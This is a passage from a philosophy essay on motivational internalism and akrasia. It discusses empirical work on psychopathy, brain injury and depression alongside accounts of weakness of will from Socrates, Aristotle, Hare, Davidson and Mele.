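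Across these studies, between 16% and 85% of people credit an unmoved person with moral understanding or a moral opinion, depending on the story and the wording. This range excludes the case of the politician who had never cared about the poor. It would be rash to base either theory on these numbers. At most, they count against the claim that every competent speaker can see that amoralists are impossible, since many speakers don't see this.

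### A claim about concepts, not causes

According to Eggers, in *The motivation argument and motivational internalism*, Hume seems to have been making psychological observations when he connected morality with motivation, whereas his modern followers usually make a claim about the concept of a moral judgement. Readers can easily confuse the two and take internalism to mean that seeing that an act is wrong produces a motive to avoid it.

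Jon Tresan draws a helpful comparison with planets. Suppose that something counts as a planet only if it orbits a star. Then all planets necessarily orbit stars, but not because something in their nature keeps them in orbit. If a passing star threw Neptune into empty space, Neptune would stop being a planet, though its mass, atmosphere and storms would stay the same.

A moral judgement might be like this. Perhaps the translator's belief that keeping the £200 is wrong counts as a *moral* belief only if some motivation accompanies it. The belief could be an ordinary one that has no power to move anybody, and the motivation could come from her upbringing or her sympathy for the client. If the motivation disappeared, her belief would no longer count as moral, but she might still understand the case in the same way and be able to give the same arguments. Tresan's own version is communal, so her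 indifference alone would not stop her belief from counting as moral.

An internalist can therefore say that the indifferent person has only a "schmoral" belief that it is wrong to keep the money, but this doesn't show that such a person is impossible. Nor does it help a realist who hoped that moral knowledge would guarantee motivation. He can no longer say that she knows in the full sense that keeping the money is wrong, but he also can't say that more knowledge would move her. The same problem arises if non-cognitivists are right and a moral judgement is an attitude of disapproval. Someone without the disapproval would then be making no moral judgement, but might still know every fact that those who disapprove know.

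Some internalists also make a causal claim. Milevski thinks the motivation follows from the content of the judgement. Like McDowell, who thinks that virtuous people see something indifferent people miss, he then has to say what the indifferent person has got wrong without mentioning that she doesn't care.

*Normative Judgments Motivation and Evolution* argues on evolutionary grounds that judgements about what to do probably influence our motives directly. Such judgements would have helped early humans to plan and co-operate if they could shape motivation, and a direct mechanism would have been more reliable than an indirect one. The argument assumes that evolution favoured the more reliable mechanism, which it doesn't always do. Even if the conclusion is true, the mechanism could work in most people and fail in some, as eyesight does. We can't tell from the definition of "moral judgement"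 whether anyone still understands right and wrong when the motivation fails, because that is a question about actual people.

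## Evidence from psychopathy, brain injury and depression

Some people with psychopathy, frontal brain injuries or severe depression seem to know that an act is wrong but not care. If the translator were one of them, she might be a counterexample to the simplest form of judgement internalism, which holds that a sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation. But she would have to judge for herself that keeping the £200 is wrong, not just know that other people would say so. She would also have to have no motivation to return it, not even a faint or outweighed one.

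### Can psychopaths tell moral rules from school rules?

Psychopaths tend to be superficially charming, dishonest and impulsive, with little empathy or guilt. Researchers often identify them using the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which a clinician scores from 0 to 40 after interviewing the person and reading their medical and criminal records.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave psychopaths a test other researchers had designed for children. According to *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2014), children as young as three agree that talking in class is acceptable if the teacher allows it, but not that pulling hair is. They treat the rule against talking as a convention and the rule against pulling hair as a moral rule, which doesn't depend on anyone's authority. Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other patients in English secure hospitals. Most of the psychopaths didn't draw this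 distinction, while the other patients did. The psychopaths were also less likely to say an act was wrong because it hurt somebody.

Blair attributed these results to a lack of empathy. Someone who is indifferent to a child's pain may not think it gives them a reason not to pull her hair if the teacher allows hair-pulling. An internalist can add that a person who can't tell moral rules from school rules doesn't really understand the word "wrong". Psychopaths would then not be making moral judgements, so they would not be counterexamples to internalism.

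But the psychopaths' mistakes don't fit this explanation very well. If they had thought of hair-pulling as just another breach of school rules, they should have said that the teacher could permit it. Instead, they tended to say that no breach of either kind was acceptable, even with permission. They may have condemned everything because they hoped to leave a secure hospital and were trying to look reformed.

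Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs*, changed the test so that nobody could do well by condemning everything. They told 109 imprisoned offenders how many of the acts were moral violations and asked them to pick those out. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but his IQ and some of the narrower traits that make up psychopathy did. According to Levy, these traits included the emotional ones, such as a lack of guilt, so Blair may have been right about a smaller effect. Aharoni and colleagues concluded only that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

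Their sample was more than five times as large as Blair's, and their result is more convincing. But their test also has a weakness, because an offender who knows that half the acts are moral violations can score well by working out which ones other people regard as violations. He might be using "wrong" in inverted commas, as Hare thought amoralists do.

*Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that tried to separate people's personal standards from their knowledge of society's. Researchers gave American online workers a set of dilemmas and asked some whether they personally found the act acceptable, and others whether society would. If people with psychopathic traits differed only in what they knew about society's standards, their traits should have predicted the answers to both questions equally well. The results suggested that personal standards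 and knowledge of society's standards both play a part. But the participants were ordinary workers with more or fewer psychopathic traits, and probably few of them resembled Blair's patients.

### Dilemmas and moral reasoning

A better-known study supports the popular view that psychopaths understand morality perfectly well. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), compared 14 psychopaths with 23 other offenders from the same Dutch forensic hospital and 35 healthy men. Each man read 21 dilemmas. In one, he could stop a runaway trolley from killing five people by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. In another, he could save the five by flipping a switch to send the trolley towards one person. All three groups were less willing to cause harm by direct physical contact than from a distance, and they did not differ significantly in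 how often they would cause harm (p = 0.81).

With so few psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a real difference. It had a good chance of detecting one between the psychopaths and the healthy men only if the groups differed by at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is a large effect in psychology. It is also unclear how psychopathic the first group was. Its members needed at least 26 points on the checklist, but if they all met that cutoff, the reported average of 27.08 and standard deviation of 8.61 can't both be correct.

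The wording of the question is a bigger problem. Cima and colleagues asked "Would you X?", which concerns what a man would do, not what he thinks is right. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, found that French university students with more psychopathic traits differed from the others in what they would choose to do but not in what they judged acceptable. This supports the idea that some people know what is right but don't care. It also makes the Dutch result more puzzling, because real psychopaths should then have answered differently from non-psychopaths when asked what they would do.

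Cima and colleagues also asked the men directly how important it is to keep promises or not to steal. The psychopaths again gave much the same answers as everyone else. These answers are weak evidence of what the men believed, though, because anyone can say that stealing is bad, and offenders in a forensic hospital have good reason to say it.

Other studies have found different results. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, combined 23 studies with a total of 4,376 participants. The studies included sacrificial dilemmas, like the footbridge case, and tests of moral reasoning, in which people explain or rank reasons for a decision, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. The connection between psychopathy and unusual answers was expressed as a correlation, where 0 means no connection and 1 means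 a perfect one.

| Studies | Samples | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | 0.14 |
| Sacrificial dilemmas | 17 | 0.16 |
| Moral reasoning | 11 | 0.10 |
| Published | 20 | 0.18 |
| Unpublished | 7 | 0.03 |

The overall correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, with psychopathy accounting for about 2% of the variation in people's answers. The correlations for moral reasoning and for unpublished studies were not clearly different from zero. Individual results varied widely, from -0.41 to 0.67, so the average may combine quite different effects. Different psychopathic traits may have opposite effects. *Rational, emotional, or both* reports that four groups of traits on the checklist were associated with contrasting decisions in dilemmas, which a total score would hide. Marshall and colleagues found little sign of this, but had few studies to test it with.

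Their figures are weaker evidence about psychopaths than they may seem. Fewer than one in ten participants belonged to a forensic or psychiatric sample, and most of the others were students or members of the public. Marshall and colleagues also counted a greater willingness to sacrifice one person for five as a sign of abnormal moral judgement, so a committed utilitarian's answers would count as abnormal. They did not include tests like Blair's, so their figures can't settle whether he or Aharoni and colleagues were right.

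Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, suggest that ordinary dilemmas measure the wrong thing, because people can often answer them by applying an abstract principle, even if they have no feeling for the victim. In their study, people with more psychopathic traits made different judgements about frightening somebody, but hardly differed on physical harm. If this is right, a psychopath may know that violence is wrong and still fail to see what is wrong with threats.

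These studies make it hard to believe that psychopaths in general have no idea of right and wrong. They provide much less evidence about motivation. Cima and colleagues report that cortisol, a stress hormone, did not rise significantly in their psychopaths during a stressful test, but a person can stay calm under stress and still want to keep a promise. Crimes do not prove that motivation is absent either, because a man who robs a shop may have felt some reluctance but wanted the money much more.

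### Roskies's argument from brain injury

People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, give externalists a different kind of case. Many were ordinary, responsible adults before the injury. Leary (2017), in *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths*, calls their profile puzzling because they seem to keep their intelligence and skill at practical reasoning but continually make poor decisions.

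The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues studied one such patient, whom Damasio calls Elliot. Surgeons had removed a brain tumour when he was in his thirties. His intelligence remained high, but he lost his job, went bankrupt and divorced twice. In the laboratory he could suggest sensible solutions to social problems and reasoned about moral dilemmas as well as most adults. But after listing many things a person could do in one situation, he said he still wouldn't know what to do.

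Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational*, used patients like Elliot against internalism. She thinks that internalists either make a claim too weak to be interesting or make a substantial claim that is false. Her argument for the second half runs roughly as follows:

1. These patients sincerely judge that they ought to do certain things.
2. Their judgements don't motivate them at all.
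3. So a sincere moral judgement doesn't always motivate.

To support the first step, Roskies can point out that the patients learned moral words normally before their injuries and still use them correctly. Smith's comparison of the amoralist to a woman blind from birth therefore doesn't fit these patients.

For the second step, Roskies uses the patients' behaviour and measurements of their skin conductance. When something stirs people emotionally, they sweat slightly and their skin conducts electricity better. Damasio and his colleagues showed disturbing pictures, such as scenes of mutilation and disaster, to the patients and to healthy people. Healthy people's skin responded strongly, but the patients' skin hardly responded, although it reacted normally to a loud noise. Roskies takes this as evidence that the patients' moral judgements do not motivate them.

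But skin conductance measures arousal, and people do many things they think they ought to do, like filling in a tax return, without sweating. Looking at a picture of a disaster also doesn't require anyone to judge what she ought to do. And the patients' skin did respond when the experimenters asked them to describe what they saw. The measurements suggest that the patients' emotional reactions are abnormal, but they can't show that a patient who thinks he ought to repay a debt has no wish to.

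A gambling experiment comes closer to what Roskies needs. In 1997 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues asked people to draw cards from four decks, two of which paid well at first but lost money in the long run. Some of the patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them. Healthy players began to sweat just before they reached for a bad deck, but the patients didn't. The patients' correct judgement failed to guide their behaviour, but it was a judgement about play money. They may also have wanted to avoid the bad decks but found the large immediate wins more tempting.

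### Replies to Roskies

Kennett and Fine, in *Internalism and the evidence from Psychopathy and "Acquired Sociopaths"*, reply that internalists should focus on the judgements people make when they have to act, such as "I ought to do this now". The patients' answers in the laboratory show that they can tell a psychologist what someone in a story should do, which is a different kind of judgement. There is less evidence that they judge that they themselves ought to do something now and then have no motivation to do it.

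Elliot's remark fits this reply. If he could list the options but didn't know which to take, he may never have judged what he ought to do. His failure would then have been in reaching a judgement, not in being motivated by one. But the reply limits internalism considerably. Most of a person's moral beliefs, such as the belief that slavery is wrong, don't concern anything she has to do now. If those beliefs needn't motivate her, externalists have won much of the argument.

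Michael Cholbi makes the bolder claim that the patients don't have the moral beliefs they profess. We can't observe beliefs directly, so we normally infer them from what people do as well as what they say. Cholbi thinks internalism best explains why moral beliefs usually come with motivation. If he is right, a patient's failure to act on a professed moral belief is some evidence that the patient doesn't hold it.

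Roskies (2006) replies in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* that Cholbi, by his own standards, can't explain the patients' behaviour without crediting them with moral beliefs. This seems right, since answering unfamiliar moral questions sensibly is also behaviour. If Elliot can explain why a man ought to keep a promise and apply the same reasoning to a new case, it is odd to say he has no view. Someone who lost his moral beliefs but kept his beliefs about history should also make mistakes about morality, and adult patients mostly don't. According to Cima and colleagues' account of earlier studies, patients are more willing than healthy people to harm one person directly to save several others, but they judge most other cases normally.

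The second step of Roskies's argument is less secure. Leary denies that the neuropsychological evidence supports Roskies's conclusion, and nobody has shown that the patients lack all moral motivation. Their lives after the injury are often disorganised, but a disorganised person may want to do right but forget to, or give in to an impulse.

### Injuries in childhood

The effects seem to be worse when the injury comes early. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and their colleagues described two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before the age of 16 months. One had been run over by a vehicle and the other had had surgery for a tumour. Both had normal intelligence and grew up in stable homes, but they stole, lied, neglected their own children and showed little remorse. Unlike Elliot, they also did badly on moral reasoning, and when they explained why an act was right or wrong, they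 tended to cite the risk of punishment.

Perhaps children need normal emotional responses to learn what is wrong about hurting people, while adults who have already learned it can keep that knowledge without them. This would explain why the two groups differ, and Blair could give a similar account of psychopaths, whose lack of empathy usually begins in childhood. But this explanation rests on very few patients, and their injuries were not in exactly the same place.

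To serve as an externalist's counterexample, an amoralist must understand morality and be wholly unmoved by it. People injured in infancy behave worse than those injured as adults, so they may look like better examples, but they are less likely to have the necessary understanding. Someone injured as an adult is more likely to have it but less likely to be wholly unmoved, because some of the habits and attachments he formed over decades of acting on his moral beliefs may have survived.

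### Depression and listlessness

Moral understanding seems even more secure in some cases of depression. Michael Stocker argued in 1979 that tiredness, illness or despair can weaken a person's desire for something without changing how good she thinks it is. A man in despair may see clearly how much good he could do, and his despair may be worse because he sees it and can't bring himself to care.

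In 1996, Alfred Mele described the case of a woman who has looked after her ailing uncle for years because she believes she is morally required to. Her husband and children then die in a plane crash, and she becomes clinically depressed. Mele thinks we can imagine that she still believes she ought to help her uncle but no longer has any motivation to. He calls this condition listlessness.

It would be strange to say that she has stopped understanding morality. The crash gave her no reason to change her mind about her uncle, and if she recovers, she will probably say that she knew all along that she ought to visit him but couldn't face it. Most participants in Björnsson and colleagues' study took a similar view of Anna when a personal crisis had made her listless.

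It is harder to say whether real depressed people lose *all* their motivation. Guilt is a common symptom of depression, and a woman who lies awake feeling guilty about her uncle isn't indifferent to him. Perhaps she still has some desire to visit him, but getting dressed and crossing town now seem to require enormous effort. Experiments on rewards partly support this. Michael Treadway and his colleagues found that depressed patients were less willing than healthy people to work hard for extra money but still chose the harder task some of the time, so their motivation was weak or outweighed rather than absent.

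The guilt creates a difficulty for both sides. It is among the best evidence that she still really thinks she ought to visit, but also evidence that the thought still moves her. If she felt no guilt, an externalist could argue more convincingly that her motivation had gone, but an internalist could also reply more convincingly that she was only repeating what she used to believe.

Mele avoids this problem by stipulating that the woman's motivation is gone. His case therefore tests whether we find such a state conceivable, as Svavarsdóttir's story about Patrick does. Mele's case is more persuasive because we can easily understand how grief might leave a decent person in that state, and because the woman has no reason to pretend.

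Conditional internalists don't need to contest the case. Smith cites Stocker's examples himself and treats depression as a cause of practical irrationality. Dreier can say that the woman isn't in a normal state of mind. Calling her irrational seems harsh, since grief has made her ill, but Smith uses the word to mean that something has interfered with the usual effect of her beliefs on her desires, not to criticize her.

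### Which forms of internalism could these people refute?

Suppose researchers somehow confirmed that a person with psychopathy, one with a brain injury and one with depression each sincerely judged an act wrong but had no motivation to avoid it. Any one of these cases would refute the unconditional claim that sincere moral judgement always motivates, but not every case would refute the weaker versions of that claim.

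| Confirmed case | Moral judgement motivates rational people | Moral judgement motivates psychologically normal people | The person's own related judgements must have motivated her at some time | Moral judgements must generally motivate her community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopath, unmoved all his life | Refuted if he is otherwise rational | Not refuted | Refuted | Not refuted |
| Adult with a brain injury | Probably not refuted, since his practical decisions are poor in general | Not refuted | Not refuted | Not refuted |
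| Adult injured in infancy and never moved | Probably not refuted, for the same reason | Not refuted | Refuted | Not refuted |
| Depressed woman who used to care | Not refuted, if depression makes her irrational | Not refuted | Not refuted | Not refuted |

Psychopaths would be the most damaging counterexample to the claim that moral knowledge is enough to make someone act, but the evidence that they make real moral judgements is also the most disputed. No patient could refute the version of the claim that covers only normal people, because every patient has a diagnosed disorder. Researchers would need a healthy person to test that version, such as the aid worker in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example who stops caring after 20 years.

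No experiment is likely to confirm any of these cases to everyone's satisfaction. We judge whether a man sincerely thinks that stealing is wrong by what he says, how he reasons, what he feels and what he does, but his feelings and actions are also our evidence about his motivation. When a patient says that he ought to repay a debt but neither feels nor does anything about it, an externalist can say that he has made a moral judgement and lacks motivation. An internalist can either treat his inaction as evidence that he hasn't made the judgement or say that he has a slight motive that nobody has detected. More data about the patient's skin or brain won't decide between these descriptions unless both sides first agree on what a moral judgement is.

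Victor Kumar tries to supply a neutral standard in *Psychopathy and internalism* (2020). He proposes treating moral judgement as a natural kind, which scientists can investigate as they do memory, without assuming in advance that it does or doesn't include motivation. By that standard, he argues, psychopaths' capacity for moral judgement is impaired but not absent, so they are not clear counterexamples to internalism. But he still thinks they are a problem for it, because internalism can't explain their moral deficits.

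His proposal fits the mixed results on psychopaths better than a simple yes or no. It less clearly fits Elliot or Mele's grieving woman, whose understanding of right and wrong seems largely intact. An internalist may still deny that this understanding amounts to moral judgement. Even so, teaching them ethics would not have helped either of them. The woman may already know everything about her duty to her uncle, but she can't care about him again until her depression lifts.

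## How people act against their own judgement

Most people who act against their judgement are neither ill nor indifferent. The translator may want to return the £200, judge that returning it is best even with her rent overdue, and still freely spend it on a weekend in Lisbon. This is called akrasia, Greek for a lack of mastery, which older translations render as "incontinence".

Akrasia need not involve morality. Donald Davidson gives the example of a man in bed who remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He judges that, all things considered, it would be better to stay there and sleep, but he gets up and brushes them anyway.

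Such behaviour is familiar but hard to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* contrasts it with choosing the more expensive of two holidays. That choice isn't puzzling, because the more expensive one may be better in other ways. But the translator has already counted everything Lisbon has to offer and still thinks it the worse option. If nobody is forcing her, it is unclear why she goes.

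### Socrates's denial

In Plato's *Protagoras*, which W. R. M. Lamb translated in 1924, Socrates says that most people think of knowledge as a slave that pleasure, anger, love or fear can drag about. He thinks they are wrong. They say, for example, that a man knew it was bad to eat and drink so much but did it because he was "overcome by pleasure". Socrates argues roughly as follows:

1. Pleasure is the only thing that is good in itself, and pain the only thing that is bad in itself. (When he asks people why overeating is bad, they can only mention the illness and poverty that come later, which are bad because they are painful.)
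2. So to say that pleasure overcame the man is to say that something good overcame him.
3. This good was not worth the evil that came with it, or he would have done nothing wrong. He therefore accepted a larger evil for the sake of a smaller good.
4. Nobody would knowingly make such an exchange.
5. So the man must have misjudged the amounts.

Plato's Socrates compares the mistake to the way eyesight misjudges size. Things look larger when they are near, and likewise tonight's wine seems to matter more than tomorrow's headache. An "art of measurement" would correct the error. Socrates therefore considers being overcome by pleasure a kind of ignorance, and he concludes that no one who knows, or even thinks, that a better course is open to him will continue with a worse one.

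As Mackie reads Plato, anyone who knows the Good will act on it, but people with mere opinions about it could still act against them. In the *Protagoras*, Socrates denies this too, since his words "or even thinks" cover opinion as well as knowledge. If he is right, the translator who spends the money can't even believe at the time that returning it would be better.

Step 4 is the weak point. A smaller good can't *justify* accepting a larger evil, but Socrates's opponents were explaining what *causes* people to accept it. A small pleasure could cause a man to accept a large evil if it attracted him out of proportion to its size. The comparison with eyesight suggests how this could happen, since someone who knows that a distant tower is tall still sees it as small. Measurement might likewise correct the man's beliefs about tomorrow's headache without making the wine any less attractive. Socrates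 assumes that correcting the beliefs would also reduce the attraction. Plato later compared the soul to a chariot with more than one horse, and Holton's lecture notes *Akrasia* (2009) contrast this picture with Socrates's position here.

### Aristotle's practical syllogism

In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle objects that Socrates's view "plainly contradicts the observed facts". He also rejects the compromise that people can act against their opinions but not their knowledge. He thinks this distinction makes no difference, because some people are as sure of their opinions as others are of what they know.

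His own reply is that "knowing" something can mean either having the knowledge or using it. A sleeping geometer knows Pythagoras's theorem but isn't using that knowledge. Doing wrong despite knowing that it is wrong would be strange only if the person were using that knowledge at the time.

To explain how knowledge can go unused, Aristotle describes the reasoning that leads to an action, which philosophers call a practical syllogism. It combines a general premise with a particular one:

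1. Everything sweet ought to be tasted.
2. This is sweet.

Ordinary reasoning ends in a belief, but practical reasoning ends in an action. Anyone who puts together the premises that everything sweet should be tasted and that this thing is sweet must immediately taste it, if nothing prevents them. A general premise can't lead to action on its own, because people always act in particular situations. A man may know that dry food is good for everyone and that he is a man, and still fail to notice that the food in front of him is dry.

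Aristotle describes a case of akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement, in which a man accepts a general rule that forbids him to taste a certain food. The man also believes that everything sweet is pleasant and that this food is sweet, and he has an appetite for it. The appetite makes him attend to these beliefs, and he eats. Aristotle points out that only the appetite conflicts with the rule. The beliefs don't contradict it, since a food can be both pleasant and forbidden.

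The translator would know that people shouldn't spend other people's money. She would also think that a weekend in Lisbon sounds pleasant and that £200 is enough to pay for it. On Friday she would see a cheap flight, look at her bank balance and book the flight, without really taking in that the money is the client's.

She might say aloud that it is the client's money as she books. Aristotle thinks saying this is little proof that she knows it. A drunk man can recite verses by the philosopher Empedocles, and new students can string together the phrases of a science they don't yet understand. He thinks strong passions affect the body much as sleep, madness or drink do, and that people in that state speak as actors do.

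This concedes a great deal to Socrates, as Aristotle admits. Passion disrupts only the person's grasp of the particular facts and leaves their general knowledge of right and wrong intact. His account fits someone who hits a friend in a rage, or who finishes a bag of crisps while watching television, but not someone who gives in calmly. J. L. Austin imagined taking two segments of ice cream at a college dinner where there was exactly one per person. He doesn't snatch them or wolf them down. "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse," he wrote. Austin could have said how many segments and how many people there were. Aristotle could insist that Austin hadn't fully grasped the situation, but the only evidence for this would be that he took the second segment.

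Tappolet's *Weakness of Will*, an encyclopedia entry, summarises Amélie Rorty's list of the places where practical reasoning can break down. A person may adopt a general premise that conflicts with her own aims, misread the situation, draw the wrong conclusion, or draw the right one and not act on it. Philosophers now call only the last of these strict akrasia, which means acting freely and intentionally against a judgement one still holds at that moment. Aristotle mostly explains how people misread situations or stop paying attention to them.

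Aristotle also reports an argument that people who do wrong out of conviction are better off than akratic people, because someone might talk them out of it. The akratic person already agrees that she is doing wrong, so there is nothing left to persuade her of. Aristotle quotes a proverb about this: "when water chokes, what is one to wash it down with?" He later rejects the conclusion because akratic people at least regret what they do. But the proverb fits the translator, since another lecture on property rights would not change what she does.

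### Hare's denial

R. M. Hare reached the same conclusion as Socrates. He held that moral judgements are like commands, and that a person who sincerely accepts one will obey it if able. It follows that "everyone always does what he thinks he ought to", unless something prevents him.

According to Hare, people who seem to act against their own moral judgement either can't help themselves or don't mean what they say. His example of the first kind is Medea, who acts under overwhelming passion. People of the second kind use "ought" in inverted commas, as he thought amoralists do. No doubt there are people of both kinds, but Austin seems to belong to neither.

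Hare accepted this implausible conclusion because he thought the only alternative was to give up any special connection between evaluation and action. Choosing the option one thinks worst would then be no odder than deciding which stone on a beach is the roundest and picking up another. Michael Bratman similarly worries that if judgements about what is best had no special role, they would matter only to people who happened to care about doing what is best, just as judgements about what is chic matter only to people who care about being chic. So Hare's critics need a theory on which judgements about what is best normally guide action but sometimes fail to.

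### Davidson's three principles

Davidson tried to provide one in 1970, in "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" He starts from three principles, which are roughly these:

1. If a person wants to do x more than she wants to do y, and believes herself free to do either, then she will do x if she intentionally does either of them.
2. If a person judges that it would be better to do x than y, then she wants to do x more than she wants to do y.
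3. People sometimes intentionally do y although they believe that they could do x and judge that, all things considered, x would be better.

The first principle connects wanting with acting, the second connects judging with wanting, and the third is that akrasia happens. Suppose the translator judges it better to return the money than to keep it. The second principle implies that she wants to return it more than to keep it. The first then implies that she returns it if she intentionally does either. But the third seems to imply that someone in her position could intentionally keep it.

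Davidson thinks that all three principles are true and only appear to contradict each other, because the second and third concern different kinds of judgement. While deliberating, the translator makes judgements such as "Given that the money is the client's, it is better to return it" and "Given that my rent is due, it is better to keep it". These judgements do not contradict each other, because each is conditional on a different consideration. Similarly, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the detective Hercule Poirot may think that Colonel Mustard looks guilty in light of the murder weapon and innocent in light of his alibi.

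Davidson thinks that a judgement about what is best all things considered is conditional, although in everyday speech it would count as final. Such a judgement has the form "Given everything I know that bears on this, it is better to return the money." Someone can make it without making the unconditional judgement "It is better to return the money," just as Poirot can say that all the evidence he has seen points to Mustard without having concluded that Mustard did it. Davidson applies his second principle only to unconditional judgements, and he identifies them with intentions.

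The translator could therefore act akratically in the following way:

1. She judges that, given everything she knows, it is better to return the money.
2. She also judges that, given how pleasant Lisbon would be, it is better to keep it.
3. She draws an unconditional conclusion from the second judgement and ignores the first: it is better to keep the money.
4. She then wants to keep it more than she wants to return it, and she keeps it.

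Nothing here contradicts the first two principles, and her judgements don't contradict one another. Her mistake is to draw her conclusion from a few of her reasons when she has already judged what all of them support. Davidson calls the rule she breaks the principle of continence. (Philosophers disagree about whether breaking it is always irrational, and the usual counterexample is Huckleberry Finn, who fails to turn in the runaway slave Jim although he thinks he ought to.)

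Davidson's solution is ingenious, but it seems to cover too few people. Bratman describes Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head in the morning. A friend tells him that his reasons for abstaining are obviously stronger and asks how he can think it best to drink. Sam replies that he isn't stupid enough to think that. He thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway.

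Unlike Poirot before he has named the murderer, Sam seems to have reached an unconditional verdict against drinking and to be defying it, which Davidson's first two principles rule out. Davidson could answer that Sam's words express only a conditional judgement, but his only reason to say so would be his theory. Hare was in a similar position when he had to say that anyone who acted against a moral judgement either couldn't help doing so or didn't really mean the judgement.

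### Valuing an option and being drawn to it

A simpler explanation is that Davidson's second principle is false. Alfred Mele thinks a person can value one option more highly but be more strongly drawn to another. The translator might rate returning the money 8 out of 10 for how good it would be, and Lisbon 3. If she rated how strongly each attracts her on Friday afternoon, Lisbon might get 7 and returning the money 4. She would then do what she most wanted, as Davidson's first principle requires, while still judging it the worse option. Sam can be described in the same way.

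Mele offers several reasons why people's desires can diverge from their judgement. One is that people want rewards that are close at hand more strongly than they think those rewards deserve. Socrates made a similar observation about near and distant pleasures, but Mele thinks nearness can distort a person's desires without distorting her judgement.

Julia Haas, a contributor to the Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, suggests a mechanism for weakness of will. Some neuroscience research suggests that people choose using at least three partly independent systems. A hardwired system produces automatic approach and avoidance, a habitual system repeats what has worked before, and a deliberative system compares possible outcomes. According to Haas, each system estimates the value of the options and how accurate that estimate is likely to be. The system with the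 best expected accuracy controls the choice, even when another system has found an option it rates more highly.

This could explain the man who gets up to brush his teeth. Brushing them at bedtime has been worth doing thousands of times, so his habitual system has a good record and takes control. His deliberative system has meanwhile calculated that staying in bed would be better tonight. Haas thinks Austin's ice cream case works differently. The hardwired response to something so delicious cuts short his deliberation, so he stops considering options that don't involve ice cream. This happens without any struggle, which is why he can be so calm about it.

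Agnes Moors, another contributor, doubts that habits explain so much. She cites five attempts to demonstrate habit learning in people, all of which failed. She thinks most akratic behaviour serves some goal, though often one people don't recognise. A smoker may be nearly certain that a cigarette will relieve her stress now, but think it unlikely that refusing this particular cigarette will save her from cancer. Even if both beliefs are correct for each cigarette, she may still get cancer from smoking many of them.

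If Moors is right, some smokers who seem to act against their own judgement are acting on another judgement they haven't put into words. But her explanation doesn't obviously cover Sam, who has compared tonight's wine with tomorrow's headache and knows which matters more. Haas's theory can accommodate his case if his judgement comes from the deliberative system and something else controls what he does. That is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it.

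Critics also complain, more generally, that Mele's view may explain akrasia too easily. If evaluation and desire are two different things, it is hard to see why akrasia should seem any stranger than choosing the more expensive holiday. Mele can reply that judging an option best usually makes people want it more, so we are surprised when it doesn't. He only needs to deny that this judgement always makes them want the option most.

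### How akrasia differs from compulsion

Mele's explanation raises another problem. If Lisbon attracts the translator far more than she thinks it should, it is unclear in what sense she is free to stay at home. Gary Watson argued in 1977 that she isn't. His argument, as Tappolet's *Weakness of Will* presents it, can be applied to a woman who takes another drink although she judges that she shouldn't:

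1. If she was able to resist the drink, something must explain why she didn't.
2. She can't have chosen not to resist, because making that choice would mean changing her judgement.
3. She can't have made too little effort. If she thought the effort wasn't worth it, she changed her judgement. If she underestimated how much effort it would take, she made a different kind of mistake.
4. So she was unable to resist.

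Watson accepts that people intentionally act against their judgement, but he denies that they do so freely. He still distinguishes the weak drinker, who could have resisted her desire if she had developed normal self-control, from the compulsive drinker, for whom normal self-control would not have been enough. We can blame the weak drinker, but only for failing to develop that self-control.

The second step seems to assume what Watson needs to prove, because it relies on the idea that people choose only what they judge best. But if a woman can take a drink she judges she shouldn't take, she can presumably also choose not to resist when she judges that she should. Watson would need a separate argument that she can't make this choice against her own judgement.

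Another encyclopedia entry, also called *Weakness of the Will*, questions the inference from being unable to do one thing to being compelled to do another. In its example, Bob believes he ought to order a salad, but the menu also has a hamburger, a steak and a pork sandwich, and he orders the steak. Even if he was unable to order the salad, it doesn't follow that he was compelled to order the steak, since he might have ordered the hamburger. This is correct, but it doesn't help the akratic person much, because if Bob couldn't order the salad, he wasn't free to do what he judged best.

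Michael Smith questions the first step. People sometimes fail to think of an answer they were able to think of, and remember it on the way home. We don't conclude that they lacked the ability, and there may be no interesting explanation of why they failed to use it. The same might be true of someone who fails to resist a drink.

According to *What is the difference between weakness of will and compulsion*, the orthodox view is that weakness of will differs from compulsion in how far the person is able to resist. On that view, a student who goes to a party after deciding to study is weak-willed, because he could easily have stayed at home. An addict who relapses despite his best efforts is compelled, because he could hardly have done otherwise. This ability comes in degrees, so some cases will be borderline.

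We can get some idea of where a person falls by asking what would have stopped her. In the Brains Blog discussion, Neil Levy describes Nessa, who thinks she ought to work on a paper tonight but watches Netflix. She would have worked if someone had paid her to, or if there had been less to watch. The translator would probably not have booked the flight if the client had rung on Friday morning to ask about his £200, so it is hard to believe that her urge to go to Lisbon was irresistible. This doesn't prove that she could have resisted without the call, because a strong incentive may be easier to respond to than a weak one. But most of us would blame her, and I think we would be right to.

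### Judging it best and intending to do it

Davidson held that judging unconditionally that an act is best is the same as intending to do it. In Bratman's counterexample, you can stop at one of two bookshops on your way home but not both, and you think them equally good. You can still decide on one and go there, so your evaluation didn't supply the intention. Sam's case is the reverse, since he judges that it would be best to abstain but doesn't intend to.

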